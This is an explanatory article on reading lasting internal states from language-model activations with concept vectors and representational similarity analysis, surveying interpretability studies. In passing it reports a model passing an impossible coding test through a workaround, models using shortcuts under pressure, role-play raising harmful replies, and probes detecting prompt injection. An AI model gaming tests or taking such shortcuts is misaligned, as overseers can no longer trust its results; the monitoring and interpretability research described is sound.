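# Reading a language model's internal state from the similarity pattern of its activations

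## Activations, states and similarity patterns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. For each small piece of text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have to work from these lists to find out what the model represents at a given moment. One way is to pick a concept, such as sadness, and measure how strongly it shows up in an activation. Representational similarity analysis instead records which activations resemble each other, and compares that pattern between models, between layers of one model, or between moments in one text.

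The two routes may give different answers over a long input. Suppose a model has read four thousand words of a story in which a girl loses her brother in a house fire, and the next sentence is "A bus stopped at the corner." Nothing in that sentence is sad. If the fire still affects how the model processes what follows, the model is in a state, meaning a condition that outlasts the current words and affects later ones. To detect that state, we need to know what in the model's activations at the word "bus" would show it. We use "state" here without claiming that the model feels anything. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studies representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stresses that its findings do not imply any subjective experience.

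### How a late word gets its activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, an ordered list of (typically) a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32. An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the standard account of how these vectors develop. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it:

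h(after the layer) = h(before) + F(Norm(h(before)))

Here h is the token's vector, Norm rescales it to a standard size, and F is the layer's own computation.

Part of F works on each token separately. The other part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a key and a value from each token's vector. The key is a label that later tokens match against, and the value is the content they receive when they match. The model stores these keys and values to avoid recomputing them. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) points out that information moves between positions only through this store. The earlier vectors do not change, as *Curved Inference* (2025) notes, so reading the bus sentence cannot alter anything the model computed while reading about the fire.

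The store of keys and values holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports a direct test in which six models each generated 30 tokens with the store and then again without it, recomputing the whole text at every step. The two outputs were identical for all six models. Thirty tokens is a short run, but the architecture implies the same result, since the model computes every key and value from a residual stream.

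The model starts processing "bus" from the same vector the word would have in a timetable, so any information about the fire has to reach it through attention. Sofroniew and colleagues contrast this with the brain, where ongoing activity maintains a state from one moment to the next. A transformer can look up earlier material when it is relevant, so a state can last without a continuously active signal.

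### Three quantities called "magnitude"

Researchers use "magnitude" and "strength" for at least three quantities, and a claim about one of them often fails for the others.

The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Activation strength is the activation's projection on a concept vector, or how far it extends in the direction that represents a concept such as "sad". For example, the activation (3, 4) has norm 5, and its activation strength is 3 if the concept vector lies along the first axis. Changing the 4 to 40 raises the norm to about 40 but leaves the activation strength at 3.

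The norm is a poor guide to what a model represents. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mean norm grew across five sampled layers by a factor of 3.1 in one model and 8.8 in another, and that at the same layer two of the models had norms 4.8 to 20.1 times larger than the third. Most of that growth makes little difference to the next layer, because Norm rescales the vector before the layer works on it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore concludes that computation depends far more on an activation's direction than on its scale. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that norms also vary little across inputs in seven models, and that a few huge entries make up much of the length and stay roughly constant whatever the text. We could therefore learn very little about the fire from a longer vector at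 "bus". The norm is still useful as a unit of measurement. When Sofroniew and colleagues add a concept vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour, a technique called steering, they state the strength of the added vector as a fraction of the average norm at that layer.

Activation strength measures a concept only as well as the concept vector represents it. For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onward, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed directions that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues. The resulting vectors respond to meaning, not just vocabulary. When a user claims to feel great after taking Tylenol, changing only the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raises the strength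 of "terrified" in the later layers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions, called features. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes a feature as active when the activation has a significant component along its direction. This differs from projecting onto a chosen vector because nobody picks the feature's meaning in advance, most features are zero for most tokens, and a feature's value also depends on which other features the autoencoder has available. An activation can therefore have a modest positive strength along a "sad" vector while a feature that researchers have labelled "sadness" is exactly zero, without either measurement being wrong.

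### From one strength to a pattern

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives the usual reason for comparing activations by angle: straight-line distance mixes up what a vector represents with how intensely it does so, and with the growth of the norm from layer to layer. Cosine similarity keeps only the angle. In words, multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths:

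cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

A dissimilarity matrix applies such a comparison to every pair in a set of items. Its entry for items i and j is

D(i, j) = 1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the model's activation for item i. In neuroscience, MRC CBU's *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience by analyzing representational similarity* uses 1 minus the correlation instead, and the choice of measure has consequences of its own. Either way the table is symmetric, with zeros down the diagonal, so 171 emotions give 14,535 distinct entries. Some researchers keep the similarities and skip the subtraction, which *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) treats as equivalent. Representational similarity analysis then takes two such tables over the same items and correlates them. *The Geometry of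 Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) is a recent case, with a 171-by-171 table for each of six models.

A single activation has no similarity matrix, but it does have a cosine with each vector in a fixed set. The list of these cosines, for instance 171 numbers for the word "bus", is its anchor profile. The profile is just the full set of activation strengths divided by the activation's norm, so if those strengths contain no trace of the fire, neither does the profile. It can still show a small shift across many concepts at once, where a reading of "sad" alone would look like noise.

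Two sets of concept vectors can also have nearly the same similarity pattern even when the vectors differ. Sofroniew and colleagues derived one set of emotion vectors for the current speaker in a dialogue and another for the other party. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, but the similarities among emotions were closely alike in the two sets. In both, fear was near anxiety and far from joy. This match is evidence that the model organises emotions in the same way for both parties, but it does not show whose emotion is at issue.

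### What "still in the state" could mean

The state could be a constant signal, present at every token from the fire onward. The activation at "bus" should then differ from the activation at the same word after a dull story of the same length, and it should differ by about as much at "corner", so a reading at any neutral word would do. Something like this does happen over short distances. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two versions of a message about a marriage, saying that things had lately been "really hard" or "really good", and followed both with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the late layers, the "happy" reading still differed between the versions on the shared words, most of all at "throwing", and then persisted at a low level. However, this test covered one sentence rather than four thousand words, and the same researchers looked for a signal that marks a speaker's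 emotion at every token and did not find a convincing one.

Or the signal could be absent at "bus" and return when it is relevant, such as when the text mentions the girl or the model has to write her next line. In sixteen test scenarios, Sofroniew and colleagues described two people with different emotions and then referred back to each. At a word such as "her", the signal for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the signal for the other person's emotion stayed low. If the signal works this way, a blank reading at "bus" is expected and is not evidence against the state. Averaging over all the tokens of a chapter would be misleading, because the many empty readings would dilute the few strong ones.

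The information may also stay in the keys and values of the fire scene, where the model first computed it, and the model may retrieve it by attention at later tokens. The activation at "bus" may then contain nothing about the fire, and measuring strength or similarity at that word would not reveal the information. The test in this case has to change the earlier tokens, by hiding them from attention or swapping them for tokens from another story, and check whether the later output changes.

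These possibilities overlap, because a returning signal could most obviously return through stored information, and even a constant signal would need attention to write it again at each token. Finding the signal at a neutral word late in the text can therefore support a constant signal, but its absence there can't separate a returning signal from stored information, since both allow it. A relevant word is more useful for separating them. If the signal returns, an emotion concept should be readable at that word, whereas stored information might shape the output without such a concept appearing.

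A model can also store information that it hardly uses. Wu and Shomali gave models statements such as which box holds a needle, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. They then hid the original statements from the part of the model that answers, leaving it only the keys and values of the instruction. The models named the right item in at most 6 per cent of cases. When Wu and Shomali trained a small add-on to the answering part, without changing the stored keys and values, the figure rose to between 75 and 100 per cent. The keys and values must therefore have held the contents of the boxes before the training.

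The untrained model used something more like an address, which indicated the variable to read. In a version with variables, b was 18, c was 20, and the operation was a = b + 1. Wu and Shomali replaced the keys and values of that line with those from a = c + 1. The model then answered 21, the value of c + 1, in 64 per cent of cases, against under 1 per cent without the replacement. Emotional content in a story may well behave differently from a swap of boxes. Still, finding information about the fire in the stored vectors of chapter one would not show that the model uses it at "bus".

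### Where the method came from

Representational similarity analysis began, at least for artificial networks, as an answer to a philosophical objection. Paul Churchland had proposed that a neural network captures similarity of meaning by the closeness of its activation vectors. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that two networks can have different numbers of units and different connections, so nobody could say whether they represent a thing in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that two networks can be compared even if their dimensions don't match. They measured the distance between every pair of activations that m stimuli produced in one network, which gives m(m−1)/2 distances, did the same for the other network with the same stimuli, and correlated the two lists.

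One test used small networks that learned to sort colour samples into five named colours from four different numerical encodings of the light. The similarity patterns of networks that had the same encoding but different random starting weights correlated above 0.87. Across three of the encodings the correlations were above 0.8, and they were somewhat lower for the fourth, which only numbered the samples in order. Some of this agreement was already in the inputs, where two of the encodings correlated at nearly 1. The binary encoding is better evidence, since its inputs correlated with those two at only about 0.6. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which would push their representations towards similar groupings whatever the encoding.

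Neuroscience had a version of the same problem. Researchers could present the same stimuli to a brain and a computational model, but they didn't know which units in the model corresponded to which small blocks of tissue in a brain scan. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing dissimilarity matrices instead, and used responses to visual objects to relate two regions of the human visual system to a range of models. The review *Representational maps in the brain* traces the approach back to older psychological work on similarity and describes how the same group used it to compare human brain scans with recordings from single cells in monkeys.

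The method kept most of its original purpose when researchers applied it to language models. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019), which credits Laakso and Cottrell's later paper of 2000, compared several models with each other and with brain scans of people reading a Harry Potter chapter. It also compared each model with itself while varying how many earlier sentences the model received. In BERT, an early transformer, every added sentence kept changing the similarity pattern.

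That last comparison is closer to the case of the bus. Units within one model at one layer already match, so the reason for using a similarity pattern here is that a fixed direction may not keep its meaning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers to questions on the topic of a conversation could reverse their position along a "factual" direction as the conversation went on, while answers to generic questions stayed roughly where they were. A pattern of relations might stay the same through a change that makes a single projection misleading.

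The similarity pattern can also fail to show a signal that a projection would detect. Laakso and Cottrell note that their distances stay the same if every point shifts by the same amount. A signal that is the same at every token would be such a shift. The distances among the words of the bus sentence would then be the same after the fire as after a dull story, and only a comparison with something outside the sentence, such as a fixed set of concept vectors, could reveal the difference.

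## What readings of activation strength show over a long text

Activation strength can reveal a signal that is the same at every token, so it is the obvious first measurement at the word "bus". The meaning of that measurement depends on how researchers made the vector.

### Making and reading a concept vector

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a chef receiving a harsh review or a neighbour wanting to install a fence. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the character's feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, speech, thoughts and setting. Since every emotion had the same topics, differences in subject matter should largely average out.

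Let m(e) be the average activation at one layer for emotion e, taken from the fiftieth token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector is then this average minus the average over all the emotions:

v(e) = m(e) − (1/171) Σ m(k)

The sum runs over all 171 emotions, and the subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The neutral dialogues that they used to clean the vectors were about things like code, facts and office work. They removed the directions, u, along which activations on these dialogues varied most, using enough directions to account for half of the variance:

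v(e) ← v(e) − Σ (v(e) · u) u

Without this cleaning step, a "sad" reading might change because the text had switched from conversation to code. The step made readings vary less from token to token, but the uncleaned vectors led to the same qualitative findings.

For a token with activation a, the activation strength is then

strength = (a · v(e)) / ‖v(e)‖

Reading activation strength at every token gives a curve along the text. Most published readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

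In the original stories, the readings were generally highest where the text expressed or implied the emotion, and were not uniform across the story. This bears on the question of lasting states because the method favored constant signals. The average ran from the fiftieth token to the end of each story, so a signal present throughout that span would have entered it at full size, while one present only in the emotional sentences would have been diluted by all the other tokens.

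### How quickly the readings change

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whose emotion the vectors track by writing eight prompts in which the user's feelings should differ from the tone of a sensible reply. In one, the user says that AI systems make them really nervous. In another, the user has decided to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers read the emotion vectors at a full stop near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11. In all eight cases the "loving" reading rose substantially at the colon, whatever the user had expressed.

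They then had the model write twenty tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with these averages, compared with 0.59 for readings at the user's full stop. Activations at the colon therefore seem to represent the emotional content of what the model is about to write.

The correlation is as low as 0.11 partly because the researchers chose prompts where the two parties' emotions should differ. It does show that the readings change quickly, within the few tokens between the full stop and the colon. It does not show that the model no longer represents the user's feelings. The vectors made from stories resemble those for the current speaker, so a user's fear could fade from these readings but remain visible along the separate vectors for the other party. Those separate vectors also seem to include how the current speaker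 might react to the user's feelings, so they don't measure the user's feelings alone.

Longer transcripts show the same quick changes. During one coding session, the model wrote in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." The "desperate" reading rose and the "happy" reading fell, although "happy" had been active moments earlier on a clause about the user wanting to continue. In another transcript, the model faced a programming task with a test that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose as attempts failed, and dropped once a workaround passed the tests. Sofroniew and colleagues found their case studies among the transcripts with the highest average readings, so we can't infer from these examples how often such patterns occur.

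The programming example also shows how a reading can stay high over a long stretch of text without any lasting signal, because each new passage was about another failure and could raise the reading again. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this may explain why an assistant's emotional tone looks consistent across a conversation. They describe the vectors as tracking the locally operative emotion concept, the one relevant to the current or next few words.

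The main evidence on the other side is their pair of messages that describe a marriage as going badly or well before an identical sentence about an anniversary party. In the early layers, the "happy" readings differed most at the words "hard" and "good" and hardly at all on the shared words. In the late layers, the difference persisted through the shared sentence and became very pronounced at the colon before the reply.

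That rules out the idea that a reading depends only on the current word, but it is weaker evidence for a state. The opening was still relevant to the party sentence, because a struggling couple's party is a different event from a happy couple's, and different words are likely to follow. The bus has no such connection with the fire. The large difference at the colon, where the model has to prepare a reply, also fits a signal that returns when needed at least as well as it fits a constant one.

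### The search for a signal at every token

The story vectors might miss a lasting emotion because researchers made them from passages that displayed the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to build a probe, a classifier trained on activations, that would recognise a speaker's emotion even when the speaker's words didn't express it. They generated dialogues that each opened with a preamble describing a character's emotional state. In one condition the character expressed the emotion naturally, and in another the character hid it. In the other three, the character didn't express the emotion and instead discussed a neutral topic, wrote a story or talked about other people.

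The researchers pooled the dialogues, took activations from the character's turns, and trained a logistic regression to choose among fifteen emotions. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time. On the held-out tenth of the data, accuracy was 71.3 per cent for naturally expressed emotions and 76.0 per cent for hidden ones. For unexpressed emotions, it was 38.6 per cent with a neutral topic, 76.0 per cent with story writing and 82.6 per cent with talk about others.

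These high scores may not mean that the search succeeded. Even the neutral-topic score, the closest of the five to the bus sentence, is nearly six times chance. But the same process generated the held-back dialogues and the training data, so any habit of the writing model that went with a given emotion would help the classifier on both. Oddly, the probe also did better on people discussing others than on people expressing their own feelings. Perhaps the character's emotion influenced what the writing model had them say about other people, in which case the words alone would reveal the emotion.

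Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents. The passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content, and the readings were very low overall. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training dialogues. They also found a representation of situations in which a character deflects an emotion, for instance by staying outwardly calm where anger would be expected.

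They infer from this failure that if the model does represent a character's emotion all the time, it probably does so either nonlinearly or in the keys and values of earlier tokens. The probe could not have detected either. A logistic regression multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can only detect an emotion that shifts activations in a consistent direction. Suppose two entries had the same sign when a character was sad, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs when the character was happy, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both emotions would average to (0, 0), and no weighted sum could separate them, even though the two entries together would fully determine the emotion.

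The probe used activations from the character's turns, so it could not detect an emotion that the model had stored in the keys and values while reading the preamble and had not yet retrieved. Even an arbitrarily flexible classifier could not detect the emotion from those activations.

A less interesting possible explanation is also that the model has no lasting emotional state of this kind. Another is that a constant linear signal exists, but the classifier never learned the right direction because the training dialogues contained easier clues. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed persistently active representations.

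### Traces that last for hundreds of tokens

A more flexible classifier can at least partly address the first of their two possibilities. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) tested how long a user's emotion remains detectable while a model writes its reply. They gave emotional Reddit-style messages to two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and had each write up to 512 tokens. They then trained a probe to predict the emotion of the original message from the activation at one token of the reply and that token's position. They trained it on tokens from random positions and plotted its accuracy from the start of the reply to token 400.

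The probe's accuracy fell over the course of the reply, at a rate that depended on the emotion. Anger and fear stayed detectable longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded much faster. Zhang and Zhong's explanation is that a trained assistant gives an angry or frightened user a long calming or explanatory reply, but acknowledges good news only briefly before turning neutral. If they are right, the probe detects the tone of the text the model is producing.

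Their other results suggest that tone may not be the full explanation. When they had another model label the emotion of Qwen3-4B's replies, only 18 per cent of the replies to angry messages expressed anger, while 81 per cent of the replies to joyful messages expressed joy. Yet the anger signal lasted longer, so the probe can't have been relying only on replies that echoed the user's feeling. It may have detected the soothing manner of the replies or their subject matter, since a complaint about a landlord leads to a different reply from a worry about a lump.

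A useful control would give a model the same replies without the original messages. If a probe could recover the user's emotion just as well from those activations, the information would be in the words of the reply, and the experiment would be no evidence of an internal state behind them. Zhang and Zhong did not report such a test. The labels also add noise, because a language model assigned them all. One message labeled "sadness" in their paper is excited praise for something beautiful.

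Another way to look for lasting signals is to leave emotion aside and see which features of an activation last longest. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, started with ordinary sparse autoencoders, which compute their features from each token separately. They took the tokens where a feature was active and measured how far later activations still extended along that feature's direction. Their persistence score after τ tokens is

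R(τ) = (P(τ) − P̄) / (P(0) − P̄)

where P(0) is the average projection at the moment the feature is active, P(τ) is the average τ tokens later, and P̄ is the average over all tokens. For example, if a feature's projection averages 2 overall, 10 when it is active and 4 fifty tokens later, then R(50) is 2/8, or 0.25.

In two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the score fell more slowly in natural documents than in a control made by stringing together sentences from different documents. This is direct evidence that the models' activations change more slowly when the text is continuous, but it doesn't show why. A natural document stays on its subject, so later sentences may raise the same projection again. The control removes both the earlier context and the later sentences on the same subject, so it can't distinguish a signal that persists from one that later sentences produce again.

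Luo and colleagues went on to train an autoencoder that has a memory of its own. Each feature keeps a running value h, updated at every token:

h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activity at the present token, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each feature. When λ is near 0, the value follows the current token, while at 0.99 the effect of a single token takes about 69 tokens to halve. Training tends to produce a high λ where the old value helps to reconstruct later activations, so the slow features don't have to be chosen in advance. Most of the 16,384 features were fast, and the researchers classed the top 1 per cent by λ, about 164 features, as slow.

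The slow features mostly tracked the topic. In one test, the researchers joined exam questions from different academic subjects into a single sequence. A linear classifier that used only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one that used features the researchers had picked using the subject labels. The slow features were also harder to explain from the snippets of text where they were most active. If Pythia or Gemma had a slow feature for house fires, it might well still be active at the word "bus". That would indicate what the story is about, but the same feature could also be active in a fire-safety manual.

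One of their experiments comes closer to detecting a state. They replayed transcripts of an AI agent through Gemma-2-2B, some of which contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text such as an email or web page to hijack the agent. They trained a linear classifier to detect the injection at the end of the suspicious passage and applied it, unchanged, up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the agent's later actions could not reveal the attack. With fast features or ordinary autoencoders, detection fell towards chance as the distance grew, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

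Part of that signal, however, may lie outside the language model. The running value h belongs to the autoencoder, and it would stay raised for some time even if the model's activations returned to normal at the next token. Luo and colleagues think that this carry-over and renewed activity of the same features both contribute. The difference may not matter for monitoring an agent, but it matters a lot for finding out whether Gemma itself is in a lasting state. Resetting h after the injection and reading only what the later activations supply would test this. The training sequences were also only 256 tokens long, far shorter than a four-thousand-word story.

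### Drift over many turns

Multi-turn conversations are closer to the length that interests us. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whether models gradually slip out of the helpful character their developers trained them to play. They told three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to act as each of 275 characters, ranging from a reviewer to a ghost. Each character had five versions of its instructions, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each version. The researchers discarded responses that didn't play the part, then averaged the activations over the remaining response tokens for each character. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally minus the average over the characters. An activation with a high projection on this axis resembles those of the default assistant.

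They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns and measured the average projection over each reply. During coding and writing help, the models stayed close to the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three drifted well away from it. A plot of these averages appears to show a state that builds up gradually.

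To test what determines the position on the axis, Lu and colleagues turned each user message into a vector with a separate embedding model and used it to predict the projection of the reply that followed. The latest message alone explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variance in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in the change in position since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the most recent message and less on the previous position, but note that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

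The first figure supports this conclusion better than the second. Suppose position depended only on the latest message, and successive positions in a conversation had correlation ρ and the same variance at every turn. A perfect reading of the latest message would then explain a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance in the change. If ρ is 0.8, which is plausible for a conversation that stays on one subject, that share is 10 per cent. So we would see the low figure even with no memory of earlier messages, though it could have other explanations.

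The 53 to 77 per cent figure does not rule out a lasting state either. Messages from therapy conversations differ from messages about code, so some of that figure may come from differences between kinds of conversation. Separating the effect of the message from that of the history would require sending the same message after two different conversations and comparing the replies' activations. Until someone does this, the safest description of persona drift is that the projection follows the role the current message calls for, and that some conversations keep calling for roles further from the assistant.

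The text may also drift by itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured drift in the style and content of replies, without using any activations from the models in the conversation. They had copies of the same model debate each other for twenty turns on controversial topics, turned each reply into a vector with a separate sentence-embedding model, and subtracted the average for the topic. The replies of different models started in a shared region and moved apart, towards regions typical of each model.

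Their separation score is less convincing than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. But that distance already includes the spread of both sets, so the score is always above 1, and two identical sets would score 2. Half of the eight models they list score below 2. The plotted paths are better evidence, because repeated runs with new random seeds ended in similar regions. If replies can drift this way in style, an activation averaged over a whole reply, as in the work of Lu and colleagues, will drift too, whether or not anything else has changed inside the model.

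A state should also affect what comes later, and Lu and colleagues tested this in another experiment. They told each model to play one of the 275 characters and asked an unrelated question. On the next turn they asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The correlation between the position on the axis during the first reply and the rate of harmful second replies was between 0.39 and 0.52. However, the character instruction was still in the text at the second turn, so it could have influenced both replies separately. The axis also missed an important difference between characters, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon produced more harmful replies.

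*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) found a similar mismatch between the size of a shift and its effect, in a small experiment with the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The model attempted coding tasks that no program could satisfy, then received one of eight follow-up messages with different emotional wording. Usman measured how far each wording moved the model's average final-layer activation, at the last token of its response, from the average after a calm message. An urgent message about a system being down caused the largest shift, 41.0, and the model then used the language of shortcuts in 3 of 20 runs. A message that applied pressure caused the smallest shift, 24.1, and the model used shortcut language in 11 of 20 runs.

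The exact figures don't mean much because there were so few runs and the measure was a keyword count. The pressure message also said outright that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. The model may simply have acted on that permission, and we couldn't tell from the size of a shift in its activations whether it did.

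## Computing a representational similarity analysis step by step

The size of a shift shows how far an activation has moved, but not what it has moved towards or away from. Representational similarity analysis keeps that information. It requires a series of choices, and changing almost any of them can change the result, sometimes including its sign.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) spelled out most of these choices in *From Associations to Activations* and tried several options for one of them. They studied how well a language model's answers in word-association games reflect the similarity pattern of its own activations, using eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their study is a useful example of the procedure.

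### The items and the second matrix

The items can be anything that both systems respond to, such as words, sentences or stories. Schiekiera and colleagues used 5,000 common English nouns, which form about 12.5 million pairs.

Poorly chosen items can inflate the correlation between two dissimilarity matrices. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that these matrices tend to correlate positively even when the representations are very different, because physically similar items tend to be similar in any system. If a list of emotion words includes "sad", "sadder" and "saddest", a table of spelling differences will match part of the model's matrix. It is better to include items for which rival explanations predict different distances. For example, "terrified" and "thrilled" are both intense but differ in pleasantness, so the distance between them helps show whether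 the model orders emotions by intensity or by pleasantness.

The second matrix can come from human ratings or a written hypothesis, as well as from another model, layer or moment. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, compared hypothesis matrices with the starting vectors of tokens in 339 saved versions of two models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. To test for grammar, they gave two words a distance of 0 if they were the same part of speech and 1 otherwise. As a control, they made a matrix of meaningless word classes, with the same number and sizes of classes as one of their real groupings of verbs. They warn against expecting high correlations with such simple matrices, because a high correlation would mean that the vectors encoded little besides part of speech. The scores are more informative when compared across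 hypotheses or stages of training.

Schiekiera and colleagues built their second matrices from behaviour. In a forced-choice task, they gave the model a cue noun and up to 16 other nouns, and it had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, in which each remaining noun in the vocabulary appeared exactly once. In free association, they gave the model only the cue, and it produced five words. They repeated this 126 times per cue. For each task, they made a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response. They reduced the weight of responses common to all cues, then computed the cosine between every two rows, so two nouns count as similar if they lead the model to similar answers.

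A low score may come from a problem with the second matrix. Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting activations, the activation matrices correlated at 0.43 with forced choice but only 0.18 with free association. Free association lets the model answer with any word, so two cues often share few responses and their measured similarity is noisy. Compressing the free-association table to a few hundred dimensions raised its correlation with the activations, which supports this explanation. The forced-choice correlation also varied with word frequency, from 0.47 for the most frequent third of nouns to 0.37 for the least frequent third, so scores from different sets of items are hard to compare.

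### Where to read the activations

The next choice is the layer. Schiekiera and colleagues used the residual stream after every layer and left out the vectors that enter the first layer, which contain no context and mostly identify the word. Papadimitriou and Prince studied those vectors to learn what the vocabulary itself contributes. Computing a matrix at every layer and plotting the scores is usually safer than choosing one layer in advance, but a researcher who then reports only the best layer will overstate the match.

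Words that the model splits into several tokens also need a rule for which activations to use. If "heartbroken" becomes "heart" and "broken", the activation for "heart" can't reflect the token that follows. Using the last token's activation avoids that problem. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over all the tokens, which gives every part of the word some influence but includes activations from before the word was complete.

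The same choice comes up with a sentence or a chapter. The last token can draw on everything before it, so it's a natural place to look for a summary. But the model also uses it to predict what comes next, which is probably why the readings that Sofroniew and colleagues took at the colon fitted the coming reply so well. An average over all the tokens depends less on any one word, but it weakens brief signals.

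Averaging activations across tokens also gives longer activations more influence, even if the researcher then compares only the angles of the averages. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 9) is (0.5, 4.5), which points in almost the same direction as the longer vector. A researcher who wants each token to count equally has to rescale the activations to the same length before averaging them.

Finally, the word has to appear in some text. Schiekiera and colleagues obtained an activation for each noun in four ways. One averaged activations over 50 natural sentences from the web. Another used the prompt "What is the meaning of the word" followed by the noun. The other two each placed the noun in the instructions for one of the behavioural tasks, omitting the list of candidates from the forced-choice instructions.

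### What each distance ignores

Each item now has one vector, and we need a number for how different two vectors are. Take four activations with two entries each:

a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6), c = (0, 1), d = (−1, 0)

All four have length 1. The table gives the distances between them under several procedures.

| Procedure | ab | ac | ad | bc | bd | cd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1 |
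| Cosine distance after adding (10, 0) to all four | 0.0015 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0050 |
| Cosine distance after centring | 0.29 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance, with or without (10, 0) | 0.63 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.90 | 1.41 |

Cosine distance ignores the length of each vector. If we multiply any of the four by 3, nothing in the first row changes.

Adding (10, 0) to all four vectors changes the distances drastically, even though the items keep the same positions relative to one another. The vectors become (11, 0), (10.8, 0.6), (10, 1) and (9, 0). Before the shift, a and d pointed in opposite directions. Now both point along the first axis, so their distance falls from the largest of the six to zero. The other distances become tiny, and the order of the distances changes so much that the Spearman correlation between the first two rows is about −0.24. Activations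 in real models often share a large common component, which is one source of anisotropy.

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

D(i, j) = √Σ (aᵢₖ − aⱼₖ)²

Here aᵢₖ is entry k of item i's vector, and the sum is over all entries. Anything added to both vectors cancels in the subtraction, so the shift doesn't change the last row of the table. But vector length does affect the distance. If we multiply a by 3, its distance from b rises from 0.63, the smallest of the six, to 2.28, which is more than the distance between b and d.

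Whether similarity analysis measures only pattern, or magnitude as well, therefore depends on the distance used. When every vector has length 1, as here before the shift, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures put the pairs in the same order. When lengths differ, the two measures can order the pairs differently.

Neuroscientists have also long had to choose between distance measures. Workshop slides from MRC CBU (2014) contrast Euclidean distance, which is invariant to baseline shifts, with correlation distance, which is invariant to differences in scaling. *Representational models* concentrates on Euclidean distance and a closely related measure because neither depends on the resting baseline, the brain activity that researchers subtract from each response. A language model has no resting activity, so the nearest equivalent is probably its average activation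 over some set of texts.

Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the entries of two vectors. The Pearson correlation is the cosine between the vectors after subtracting from each the mean of its own entries. Correlation distance therefore removes a shift common to all items only if the shift is equal across all entries. Changing (1, 0, 2) to (6, 5, 7) has no effect because it adds 5 to every entry, but adding (10, 0, 0) to every item generally changes the distances because it raises only the first entry.

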